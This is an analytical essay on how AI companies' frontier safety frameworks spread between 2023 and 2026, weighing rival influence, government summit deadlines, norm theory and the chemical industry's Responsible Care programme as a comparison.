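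When the companies do pace, the follower still races until it catches up. Karnofsky's close followers could therefore treat a pause as an opportunity and still slow down later. Whether they slow down depends on how much they fear a disaster, and a follower that thought the risk was small would keep racing. The companies in the model know how large the risk is, but Anthropic's ambiguous biological tests show how hard that can be to establish. The model also has only two companies, so no outsider can take advantage while both slow down.

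In this model, companies keep pacing because they fear a disaster and a renewed race. The threat of a renewed race is weaker if companies can see only each other's released models, because one of them can then race in private and build up a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing may then last only if the delay before release is short enough. Karnofsky wrote that it is very hard for a company to know how good its competitors' safeguards are, or what their internal models can do. Fudenberg and Koh suggested that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with about the same access to a company as an employee, could reveal private progress earlier.

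This seems to conflict with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so they mainly use information about capabilities to judge how much safety they can give up. Companies that can keep changing speed can also use information to catch a rival breaking a truce.

Karnofsky's objection is about pauses, which are among the most burdensome safety measures. In the basic game, being Fast is worth an extra 1 whatever the rival does. If skipping a particular safeguard were worth only 0.1, a company would gain by adopting it whenever p × t was above 0.1. With t at 2, Northgate would need just over a 5% chance that Calder would adopt it too. Nor would such a light safeguard trap a follower in second place. The same two companies could therefore compete to adopt light safeguards while neither was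 willing to slow down.

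## Did rivals or governments spread the frameworks?

Twelve companies published their first safety framework between September 2023 and March 2025. Anthropic believes its policy encouraged the next two, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the British government was asking companies for similar policies the same month Anthropic published its policy, and most of the twelve companies published theirs around an international summit in February 2025. If governments prompted all of these frameworks, Anthropic's may have had little influence on the others.

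### The timeline

The table lists the companies that METR counts as having a framework, in the order they first published one. The government events are a British request for safety policies and three international AI summits, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025.

| Company | First published | Months after Anthropic | Nearest government event |
|---|---|---|---|
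| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 0 | British request, same month |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 3 | Bletchley summit, about seven weeks earlier |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 8 | Seoul summit, four days later |
| Magic | Summer 2024 | 9 to 11 | Seoul summit, one to three months earlier |
| Naver | Summer 2024 | 9 to 11 | Seoul summit, one to three months earlier |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | Paris summit, same month |
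| G42 | February 2025 | 17 | Paris summit, same month |
| Cohere | February 2025 | 17 | Paris summit, same month |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 17 | Paris summit, same month |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 17 | Paris summit, same month |
| xAI (draft) | February 2025 | 17 | Paris summit, same month |
| NVIDIA | February or March 2025 | 17 or 18 | Paris summit, same month or the month before |

Among the less well-known of these companies, Magic is a start-up that builds coding models, Naver is a South Korean internet company, G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Cohere is a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses.

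*More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (MLex, November 2025) summarised an official international report which found that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled during the year. That is right, but all of the growth on METR's list came in the first three months, and METR had counted all twelve by March.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. It found no published framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and recommended that the French developer Mistral publish a full one. The other five were already on METR's list.

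OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind all issued new versions of their frameworks between April and September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). All five updated them again as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. OpenAI has also written a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet California and EU law.

### How far Anthropic's example goes

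In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months of its own. OpenAI took three months. Google DeepMind took eight, which is longer than "a few months" suggests, and published its framework four days before the Seoul summit.

The claim still has some support. Both companies published their frameworks before the Seoul commitments required anyone to, and both compete directly with Anthropic to build the most capable models. If frameworks spread through rivalry, we would expect these companies to react first.

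There is also good evidence that OpenAI had Anthropic's approach in mind. On 26 October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI (2023) told the British government that it was developing its own framework, which the original text called a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), a commentary from a research nonprofit that wants AI development halted, quotes OpenAI as saying it didn't use Anthropic's term because a model's abilities can jump without a significant increase in scale, for example because of better algorithms.

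OpenAI explained why it was avoiding the name "responsible scaling policy", which it had no reason to do unless it expected readers to know the name. It was therefore aware of these policies while it was writing its own. It later chose the name "Preparedness Framework" and changed the wording of its reply to match.

However, the same reply suggests that OpenAI was already moving in this direction. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. It had reviewed GPT-4, which came out six months before Anthropic's policy. OpenAI thought the board had some features of a responsible scaling policy, such as a focus on the most capable systems and an emphasis on adversarial testing. But the board decided only whether to release a model, not whether to train one.

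OpenAI had also let the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, test early versions of GPT-4 for the ability to copy themselves and gather resources. So OpenAI had worked with the originators of the framework idea before Anthropic published its framework, and could have picked up the idea directly from them.

The design of OpenAI's framework doesn't settle whether rivals or governments spread the frameworks either. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) described a 27-page document that scores each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if every score after safeguards was medium or lower, and would stop developing one if it could not bring the risk below critical. Anthropic's earlier framework shared the basic if-then idea but used a single ladder of safety levels.

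Anthropic probably made OpenAI move faster, or at least more publicly. The case that OpenAI would otherwise have had no framework is weaker, given the board, the earlier testing and the general safety promises it had made to the White House in July 2023. OpenAI's own account of its reasons also suggests that a government influenced it.

### The Bletchley request

In September 2023, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas they were asked to cover. The first was "responsible capability scaling", and the others included security, watermarking and vulnerability reporting.

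The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the press release that accompanied the replies, said this meant a company would decide in advance which risks to monitor, whom to notify if it found them, and what level of dangerous capability would make it slow down or pause. This is close to a definition of a safety framework. The government said several companies were already putting the idea into action, although MIRI's commentary noted that only Anthropic had published such a policy.

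OpenAI called its reply to the British request an update for the summit. In a companion post announcing the team that would write the framework, OpenAI presented its progress on safety as part of its contribution to the summit. It didn't name Anthropic as a reason in either document. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic had no influence, but the British request clearly gave OpenAI an occasion to announce its plans.

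OpenAI therefore had two possible reasons to publish in late 2023. The other companies that received the request are more informative. Britain published replies from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All seven answered the same questions for the same summit and could read Anthropic's policy.

The companies responded very differently. OpenAI had a framework before the end of the year, and Google DeepMind had one by the following May. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft took until February 2025. In late 2025, METR still listed Inflection as a company without one. A minister's request and a rival's example together were not enough for most of these companies.

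The companies' own attitudes also seem to have mattered. Nate Soares and Matthew Gray ranked six of the replies for MIRI, leaving out Inflection's because it arrived late. They disagreed about some of the order, but both ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the first three companies to publish frameworks, above Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. This evidence is partly circular, because Soares and Gray gave Anthropic credit for a policy it had already published and OpenAI credit for one it had announced. Still, it suggests that the companies that published early were already inclined to take severe risks seriously.

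The request was also easy to satisfy. Companies only had to describe what they were doing in each area, so they could answer every question without naming a capability that would make them stop. Gray complained that these descriptions often left little to evaluate. For example, one company offered at most $15,000 to outsiders who reported a flaw and another offered $20,000, but he could tell almost nothing from this about which company was safer.

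### The Seoul promise and the Paris deadline

The Seoul commitments were much more specific. On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to them. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the companies, which include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Samsung, IBM and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France.

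METR quotes the main promises about what a framework would contain. A company would:

- assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without further safeguards
- explain how it would choose safeguards and use them to keep risks below those thresholds
- set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold.

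In the extreme case, a company that could not keep the risks below its thresholds would not develop or release the model. Companies would set these thresholds themselves, with input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. The UK Government made an exception to the publication promise for companies that had already published.

Unlike the Bletchley request, this was easy for critics to check. By February 2025, they could go through a list of names and see who had a framework, much as campaigners could check a cage-free pledge.

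Of the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. Seven of the other thirteen published one. Naver did so within a few months, and Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI followed in February 2025. IBM summarised its existing rules, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR leaves both out of its count but describes them as responses to the commitments. The remaining four had published nothing that METR counted by late 2025.

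Four companies followed Anthropic in the sixteen months from October 2023 to January 2025. Six more did so in a single month, which is hard to explain without the deadline. The Paris summit opened on 10 February, and METR's link to Amazon's framework leads to a file whose name ends in "2-7-final-2-9", which suggests that Amazon was still changing the document the day before. The version of xAI's draft that METR links to is dated 20 February, just after the summit.

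Meta, G42 and Cohere had all promised to have their frameworks ready for the Paris summit in February 2025, and they finished them within the same few weeks. Competition doesn't explain this timing, because the three businesses are very different and nothing in the market for AI models would have led them to finish at the same time.

Of METR's twelve frameworks, three came before the Seoul summit and nine came after. The commitments may not explain all nine, because Magic and NVIDIA were not among the sixteen original signatories. They joined later, along with the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax. The UK Government added the later signatories to its published list on 7 February 2025. NVIDIA published its framework around that time, so the deadline probably mattered to it too.

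Magic had published its policy the previous summer, which makes it the best example, after Google DeepMind's, of a framework that spread without a promise to a government. As a small start-up, Magic had no obvious need to follow the largest developers, but it was building models that might soon become dangerous and could see how three other companies had approached the problem. It could also have been preparing to sign such a promise.

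Events after the Paris summit also suggest that governments, more than rivals, spread the frameworks. If competition were the main cause, more companies should have published frameworks as they caught up with the frontier. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) noted that DeepSeek's R1 reportedly performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available. Yet almost a year and a half later, in June 2026, neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had a published framework.

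All twelve companies with frameworks had signed the Seoul commitments, whereas DeepSeek and Alibaba had not. This doesn't prove that signing led companies to publish frameworks, since those willing to publish one were probably more willing to sign. Signing also didn't guarantee a framework. Zhipu, the only Chinese frontier company among the original signatories (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), still had none two years later. Seventeen Chinese developers did make a separate set of safety commitments, which included defining "realistic safety risk baselines".

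The deadline had less effect on what companies wrote. Some published on time, or nearly so, but left out some of the hardest parts. The commitments called for thresholds, but three of the twelve frameworks have none for capabilities. The commitments also included the promise not to develop a model whose risks a company could not control, yet METR found no conditions for halting development in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere, Amazon or xAI.

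### Borrowed wording

The wording of the frameworks is better evidence of where companies got their ideas than the publication dates are. The clearest case is Microsoft's framework, which sorts risks into the four grades that OpenAI used in 2023: low, medium, high and critical. The two companies also divide the grades in almost the same way for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

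In both frameworks, a model reaches the high grade if it helps an expert create a new threat, or helps someone with some relevant education create a known one. It reaches the critical grade if it helps an expert create an especially dangerous new threat, or lets people with little or no training create a known one. Both companies use the phrase "highly dangerous novel threat" for the expert case at the critical grade, although OpenAI adds the word "vector".

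Microsoft almost certainly worked either from OpenAI's text or from an earlier document that OpenAI also used. Their frameworks have the same four grades, the same combinations of skill and novelty, and the same four-word phrase. Two companies could independently decide to treat novices and experts separately, but they are much less likely to match in all these details.

This is strong evidence that a framework's contents can spread from one developer to another, but weak evidence of a race to the top. Microsoft was OpenAI's business partner and already shared a safety board with it, so it may have copied the framework because of that relationship rather than competitive pressure. Microsoft also waited fourteen months and then published just in time for the Paris summit, so OpenAI's example seems to explain the framework's wording better than its timing.

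Other similarities are weaker. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" resembles both Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" and Anthropic's "Capability Thresholds". G42 is concerned about a model that could help someone with only introductory biology experience make a weapon, while OpenAI's 2023 example was someone who had taken an introductory university biology course. Magic and OpenAI both list "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. The phrase is specialised enough to suggest a common source, and the Alignment Research Center's work on self-replication is an obvious candidate.

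Rivals can also influence Anthropic. The biological weapons threshold described in the first section, which refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", comes from the version Anthropic issued in October 2024. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had written about people with "basic training in a relevant field". OpenAI's 2025 revision changed this to "a basic relevant technical background", which is closer to Anthropic's wording. The two companies may have read each other's frameworks or talked to the same biosecurity experts.

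The companies had many chances to share ideas. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Half of the twelve companies with frameworks therefore belonged to a group that published advice on good safety practice. If they borrowed ideas through the forum, they could appear to be matching their competitors even if none of them worried about falling behind.

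Companies took a general structure and some definitions from each other, but they did not adopt most of their peers' best practices. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) estimated that a company using every leading practice already found among its peers would score 51%, almost three times the median.

### A template and a deadline

The evidence best fits the view that early developers and governments played different roles. METR and the first few companies worked out what a framework should contain. Governments then asked a much larger group to produce one by a set date.

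The Seoul commitments seem to summarize frameworks that already existed. They include thresholds, safeguards tied to those thresholds, and a willingness to stop if the safeguards fall short. Anthropic and OpenAI had published versions of all three by the end of 2023. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI said the commitments aligned "with steps we have already taken".

This would have made an agreement easier to reach. The governments needed the leading developers to sign, and those developers had little reason to refuse a promise they had already mostly kept. Karnofsky thinks it is easier to require something companies already do, and this seems to apply to voluntary promises as well as to laws. Anthropic could therefore have influenced Meta or Amazon through the governments, even if neither company cared much about what Anthropic did. The same might have happened with Northgate's two-person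 rule.

The summits also made it easier for companies to compare themselves. Britain put the Bletchley replies on a single web page, and within days outsiders were ranking them. A company that might not have noticed a rival's blog post could now see its name at the bottom of a table. Supporters of a race to the top hope for this kind of embarrassment, but here a government had to collect the material first.

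Even companies that had met the Seoul deadline early felt some need to report their progress. Just before the Paris summit, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) set out what the company had done since Bletchley and Seoul. It described the company's December 2023 framework and promised a revised version later in 2025, which came out in April.

A shared deadline can also help with the trust problem in the assurance game. When sixteen companies promise to publish by the same date, each has more reason to expect the others to act. The effect was probably small here, since publishing a framework costs a company far less than delaying a product. A shared deadline could matter more for an expensive safeguard.

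Governments are mostly responsible for how many companies have frameworks, and METR and the early developers are mostly responsible for what the frameworks contain. Without the Seoul commitments, there would probably have been four or five frameworks by early 2025 instead of twelve. Governments might still have asked for safety policies if the early frameworks hadn't existed, but the replies could have been more like those Britain received in October 2023, with long descriptions of existing work and few conditions for stopping.

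That estimate of four or five is a guess. It assumes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic would have published anyway, and that most of the companies that waited for Paris would not have published by then. Some of those companies might have published later, especially once laws began to require it.

### What the timing cannot settle

Google DeepMind is the most difficult case. It published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, where its parent company promised to produce one. It may have wanted to finish before the summit, or it may have been following Anthropic and OpenAI and taken eight months because large companies are slow. If it was preparing for the summit, a government helped to produce one of the two frameworks for which Anthropic claims credit.

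A publication date is also weak evidence of when a company started work. Microsoft or Meta could have begun drafting in 2023 after reading Anthropic's policy, then waited to publish until the Paris summit, when the document would get more attention. In that case, the deadline affected only the timing of publication. OpenAI could equally have started before Anthropic published in September 2023, in which case Anthropic's policy did not prompt OpenAI's.

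It is also unclear why sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments. Some may have wanted to please a government. Others may not have wanted to be the only leading developer missing from the list, which would be a form of competition. All sixteen names appeared on the same day, so the timing doesn't show who was following whom.

Dated drafts or candid accounts from the people who wrote the frameworks would answer some of these questions. The exact date of Donelan's September 2023 request would also help, because it isn't clear whether companies received it before or after Anthropic published its framework on September 19. If they received it before, the approaching summit may have influenced the timing of the first framework as well as the later ones.

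## Has publishing a framework become an industry norm?

Most of the twelve companies with frameworks published them around a deadline they had agreed with governments. A company that publishes only to meet a deadline may let its framework lapse once governments stop asking. A company is more likely to keep its framework if its managers, and the people whose opinions they value, think a responsible developer should have one.

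*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A common practice is a norm only if other people disapprove when someone breaks it. The paper describes how norms develop in stages among states, but AI developers might go through the same stages.

### How norms spread among states

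A norm begins with what Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, people with strong views about how others should behave. They usually act out of empathy, altruism or belief in the idea, and they work mainly by persuasion. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who had a transformative experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and promoted a treaty protecting wounded soldiers and the people who treat them. His group had to persuade commanders who regarded captured medical staff as spoils of war.

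If the entrepreneurs persuade enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point and a norm cascade begins, in which actors adopt it rapidly, largely because others have. States that already follow the norm put pressure on the rest through praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions, while campaigners and international bodies monitor them. The remaining states give in because they want to belong and to look legitimate, including to their own citizens, and because their leaders want to think well of themselves.

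In the last stage, internalisation, states follow the norm without discussing it. Lawyers, soldiers and officials learn it in training and then follow it out of habit. For example, few people now debate whether women should vote.

Women's suffrage also shows the difference between the first two stages. Twenty states adopted it between 1848 and 1930, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but after 1930 countries did so without any such pressure. Many norms never reach a tipping point, including temperance, which some of the same campaigners also fought for.

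### Has the industry passed the tipping point?

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about one third of states have adopted it. In 1930, twenty states had women's suffrage, roughly a third of those that existed. By May 1997, sixty states, also about a third, supported a ban on land mines, and 124 backed the treaty that December. Finnemore and Sikkink offer the one-third figure as a tentative hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has explained why norms tip when they do.

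When sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, three of them, or 19%, had detailed policies, according to METR. By late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by then, or 60%. On these figures, the industry is well past the tipping point of a third.

But the frameworks didn't spread as one would expect in a cascade. With twenty companies, the share passes one third at the seventh framework. Five companies had frameworks at the end of January 2025, and eleven or twelve had them about a month later because of the Paris deadline. METR's list then stayed at twelve until at least December. The rush took the share past one third and then stopped, whereas in the suffrage case the rush came after that point, when the original pressure had become unnecessary. Nine months is a short time to wait for a cascade,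 although support for the land mine ban doubled in seven.

The 60% figure also depends on which companies are counted. All twenty had promised to publish a framework, so the figure mostly measures how many kept that promise. Adding DeepSeek and Alibaba, capable developers that made no such promise, lowers the share to 55%. Adding all seventeen Chinese developers that made their own safety commitments brings the total to between 34 and 37 companies, depending on how many of the three Chinese Seoul signatories are among the seventeen.

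The answer changes again if a framework has to contain something demanding before it counts.

| What counts as adoption | Companies | Share of 20 Seoul signatories | Share of 34 to 37 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any framework on METR's list | 12 | 60% | 32% to 35% |
| A framework with capability thresholds | 9 | 45% | 24% to 26% |
| A framework with conditions for halting development | 8 | 40% | 22% to 24% |

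Every share of the signatories is above one third. If the total includes the Chinese developers, only the loosest definition reaches a third, and only if at least one of the Chinese signatories appears in both groups. The total could also be much smaller. Five of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute graded in 2026 (56%) were on METR's list. There are so few companies, and so many ways to choose which ones to count, that a rule of thumb about states can't settle whether this industry has reached a tipping point.

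Finnemore and Sikkink add that some states matter more than others. A state is critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state. A country that neither made nor used land mines was not critical to the ban. But France and Britain made them, and their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may have helped to start the cascade. A state can also be critical because others respect it, as many respected South Africa under Nelson Mandela.

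By this standard, the 19% figure understates how well frameworks started, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the companies most likely to build a dangerous model first. Frameworks from Samsung and IBM would have added less. DeepSeek is probably critical too, because its R1 model reportedly came close to OpenAI's o1.

A norm can cascade without every critical state. The norm against land mines spread even though the United States refused to sign the treaty. However, a country's mines mainly endanger people where it lays them, while a model that helped someone make a pathogen could harm people anywhere. A few critical developers staying out would therefore undermine the purpose of frameworks more than a few critical states undermined the purpose of the mine ban.

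### What changes when the actors are companies

The early history of frameworks fits the theory fairly well. METR was a norm entrepreneur that proposed a new idea and named it. The summits gave the idea a platform, and the Seoul commitments put it in writing. Finnemore and Sikkink think most norms need written rules before they cascade, because the rules make clear what counts as a breach, though the norm of women's suffrage spread without them.

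Anthropic is a more awkward norm entrepreneur than a state, because it competes for customers with the companies it is trying to persuade. New Zealand gave women the vote before Britain did, and it gained no obvious advantage over Britain when Britain followed. If Anthropic persuades a rival to spend another month on testing, however, it may win some of the rival's customers, so the rival has good reason to be suspicious of the advice, even if Anthropic means it sincerely. But a developer that has already paid for safeguards also has a commercial reason to criticise competitors that haven't, which could make the pressure on latecomers stronger than it is among states.

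The laws of war are a closer comparison than suffrage, since an army benefits directly when its enemy spares the wounded. The Red Cross convinced military leaders that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning, but it wasn't fighting on either side. METR and governments are closer to neutral than Anthropic is, and are probably better placed to persuade its rivals.

Developers also differ from governments in seeking approval from customers, staff, investors and regulators rather than from citizens and other states. Finnemore and Sikkink expect states that are insecure about their standing to adopt new norms most eagerly, and cite an argument that insecurity made Japan more open than Germany to norms about refugees. Among AI developers, insecurity doesn't seem to predict much about who publishes a framework. Magic, a little-known start-up, published one at least five months before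 Microsoft and Amazon, but Mistral and Inflection, which also had reputations to build, were still on METR's list of signatories without one in late 2025.

Finnemore and Sikkink also warn against inferring a norm from behaviour alone, so they look for the excuses people give when they depart from one. When the United States explained why it needed to keep land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised the norm against them, because otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. IBM's summary of its existing rules and Samsung's framework for AI on its own devices may be similar evidence, since both companies apparently felt obliged to publish something.

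Disapproval of developers without a framework is harder to find. METR names the six signatories that have published nothing, and the Future of Life Institute recommends that Mistral publish a full framework, but both are specialist organisations that already cared about severe risks. Some US senators, who are closer to the wider public, were reportedly surprised that not every developer had a policy like Anthropic's, although that account comes from an Anthropic co-founder. The case for a norm would be much stronger if customers refused to buy from a developer without a framework, or if its own engineers complained.

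### Pressure, imitation or shared training

Companies can grow alike for reasons other than a norm of this sort. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell became interested in why this happens partly through watching students. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* recounts that Powell saw colourfully dressed students rush into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes.

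In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that organisations in an established field grow more alike even as they try to change, and gave three reasons. The first is coercion by governments and others whose approval an organisation needs. The second is imitation, in which an organisation that is unsure what to do copies one that seems to know. The third is professional norms, which spread as people with similar training and contacts bring the same ideas to different employers.

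Coercion, imitation and professional norms would each leave different evidence. If coercion were the main reason, companies would publish close to deadlines, those facing no demand would not publish, and many frameworks would contain little more than the demand required. If imitation were the main reason, companies would publish without being asked and would copy a successful developer's arbitrary choices along with its good ideas. If professional norms mattered most, a developer that hired safety researchers from Anthropic or Google DeepMind would publish soon afterwards, and its framework would resemble their former employer's.

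The cluster of frameworks published around the Paris summit is consistent with coercion, although the pressure was mild because the commitments were voluntary. Microsoft's use of OpenAI's risk grades looks like imitation, or perhaps help from a business partner. METR's advice to several organisations and the Frontier Model Forum's meetings are the sort of contacts through which professional norms spread. Nobody seems to have checked whether companies tend to adopt frameworks after hiring staff from companies that have them, though public employment histories would make this fairly easy.

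Some of the similarity needs no social explanation. Boxenbaum notes in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that early theorists expected organisations in the same environment to take similar forms because those forms worked best there. Developers whose models are good at biology may simply notice the same danger. Later theorists added that organisations also adapt to what they believe society expects of them, which is the explanation relevant to norms.

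Frameworks that rest on coercion will probably weaken when the pressure eases. Imitation lasts as long as the leading company remains worth copying, and it can spread a weaker framework as easily as a stronger one. Professional norms are the most durable of the three because people carry them from job to job. They are also the closest to what Finnemore and Sikkink mean by internalisation.

### Signs of an internalised norm

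An internalised norm is hard to see because nobody argues about it. One sign would be that companies publish and update frameworks as routinely as they publish accounts. Some of the best-known developers are getting close to this. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all updated their frameworks since first publishing them, and Anthropic has created a job, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to carry out its policy. But the law now requires much of this activity from large developers in California, so routine publication there is now weak evidence of what the companies believe.

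Shame at breaking the rules would be better evidence of a norm. Anthropic's disclosure of its late evaluations could be an example, since outsiders would not otherwise have known about them. But it could equally reflect confidence that readers would forgive a three-day delay. The evidence would be much more convincing if a company admitted to a serious breach and its managers treated the breach as a disgrace.

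Publishing a framework seems to be becoming a norm among the leading developers, but stopping development at a threshold does not. The hardest test of a practice is whether companies keep it up when it becomes expensive. Publishing costs a large company very little, so it has hardly faced this test. Pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its earlier commitment to pause when it rewrote its policy in 2026, though it continued to publish the policy.

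### What happened when chemical companies joined

Even a norm that spreads widely may not change what companies do. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, two business school researchers, found this when they studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environmental programme. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Nash observed that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that citizens and governments distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

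King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes a programme that somewhat resembles safety frameworks. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code called for ongoing reductions without saying how large they should be. Companies assessed their own progress every year and the chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association required all its members to take part and could expel those that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

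King and Lenox wanted to know whether members polluted less as a result. They used reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and compared the prediction with its reported emissions. A company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

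Membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. That was only about a tenth of the companies, but members tended to be large and owned roughly a third of the plants. Companies were more likely to belong if they were well known, concentrated on chemicals, or polluted more than similar companies. King and Lenox had expected heavy polluters to be more likely to join, because they have the most to gain from appearing responsible.

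Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme made members worse. They were more confident that members had not improved faster than non-members because of it. Pollution across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. The rate of improvement rose after 1990, but only because companies outside the programme sped up, while members improved no faster than before it began. King and Lenox thought that Responsible Care might have drawn critics' attention to non-members. Lenox later told Duke's student newspaper that the industry had cleaned up mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency (The Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

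The study has weaknesses. Its models explain only a small part of the variation in how fast companies improved. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The codes also covered more than toxic releases, and members may have done better on accidents or worker safety.

King and Lenox argued that a common standard can act as a smoke screen by making careful and careless companies look alike, and this is the closest parallel with AI. Anthropic's framework and Naver's each take up a line or two on METR's list, though only one of them has capability thresholds. METR says that listing a document doesn't mean endorsing it, but a customer or politician who wants to know whether a company has a framework may check only the list.

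Heavy polluters were overrepresented in Responsible Care from the start, but the first three AI companies to publish frameworks were the three whose 2023 replies to the British government had been ranked highest by MIRI's commentators. The worry that careless developers are hiding behind a framework is therefore more plausible for the companies that published later, under pressure from governments.

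Nobody can yet repeat King and Lenox's test on AI developers. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because the law required every large plant to report its emissions, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers choose which evaluations to run and how much of the results to publish, and the catastrophes that frameworks are supposed to prevent have not happened often enough for a statistical comparison.

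King and Lenox thought that a programme like Responsible Care probably needs penalties and "informed outsiders" to administer them. Like Askell and colleagues after them, they contrasted it with the nuclear industry's inspection body, which twice gave its own assessment to the government regulator. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The chemical industry later moved some way in this direction. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme that outsiders would verify, according to The Duke Chronicle. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

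Anthropic's policy provides for a review that covers only whether the company followed its own procedures. Many Responsible Care members could have passed a similar review, because the Responsible Care codes also called mostly for procedures.

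## When has one developer matched another's specific safety practice?

A company can publish a framework without changing much of what it does, but copying a specific safeguard usually requires it to spend money or give up some control. Individual practices are therefore a better test than published frameworks of whether a race to the top is happening.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claimed that rivals regularly take up good practices. He wrote that many recruits join Anthropic because of something responsible it does, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he wrote, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

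He didn't say what X had been, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, added that candidates have a reason to praise X to look like a good fit for Anthropic, so rivals may misjudge how much recruits care about it. Practices we can name are more useful to look at.

### Classifiers for biological weapons

Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. About two months later, OpenAI included its own safeguards against biological misuse when it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. Like Anthropic, OpenAI acted as a precaution, without firm evidence that the system had reached OpenAI's High threshold for biology.

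Anthropic later listed classifiers among the successes of its policy, writing that "some companies" had introduced ones similar to its own. It didn't name the companies or explain how it knew they were following its example.

The order of events gives this claim only modest support, because OpenAI had already put an automated monitor for biological requests on its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, a month before Anthropic released Opus 4. The similarity between the designs isn't conclusive either. Both companies use separate AI systems to check for dangerous material, but that is a natural way to solve the problem, and the designs share no unusual detail like the wording that links Microsoft's framework to OpenAI's.

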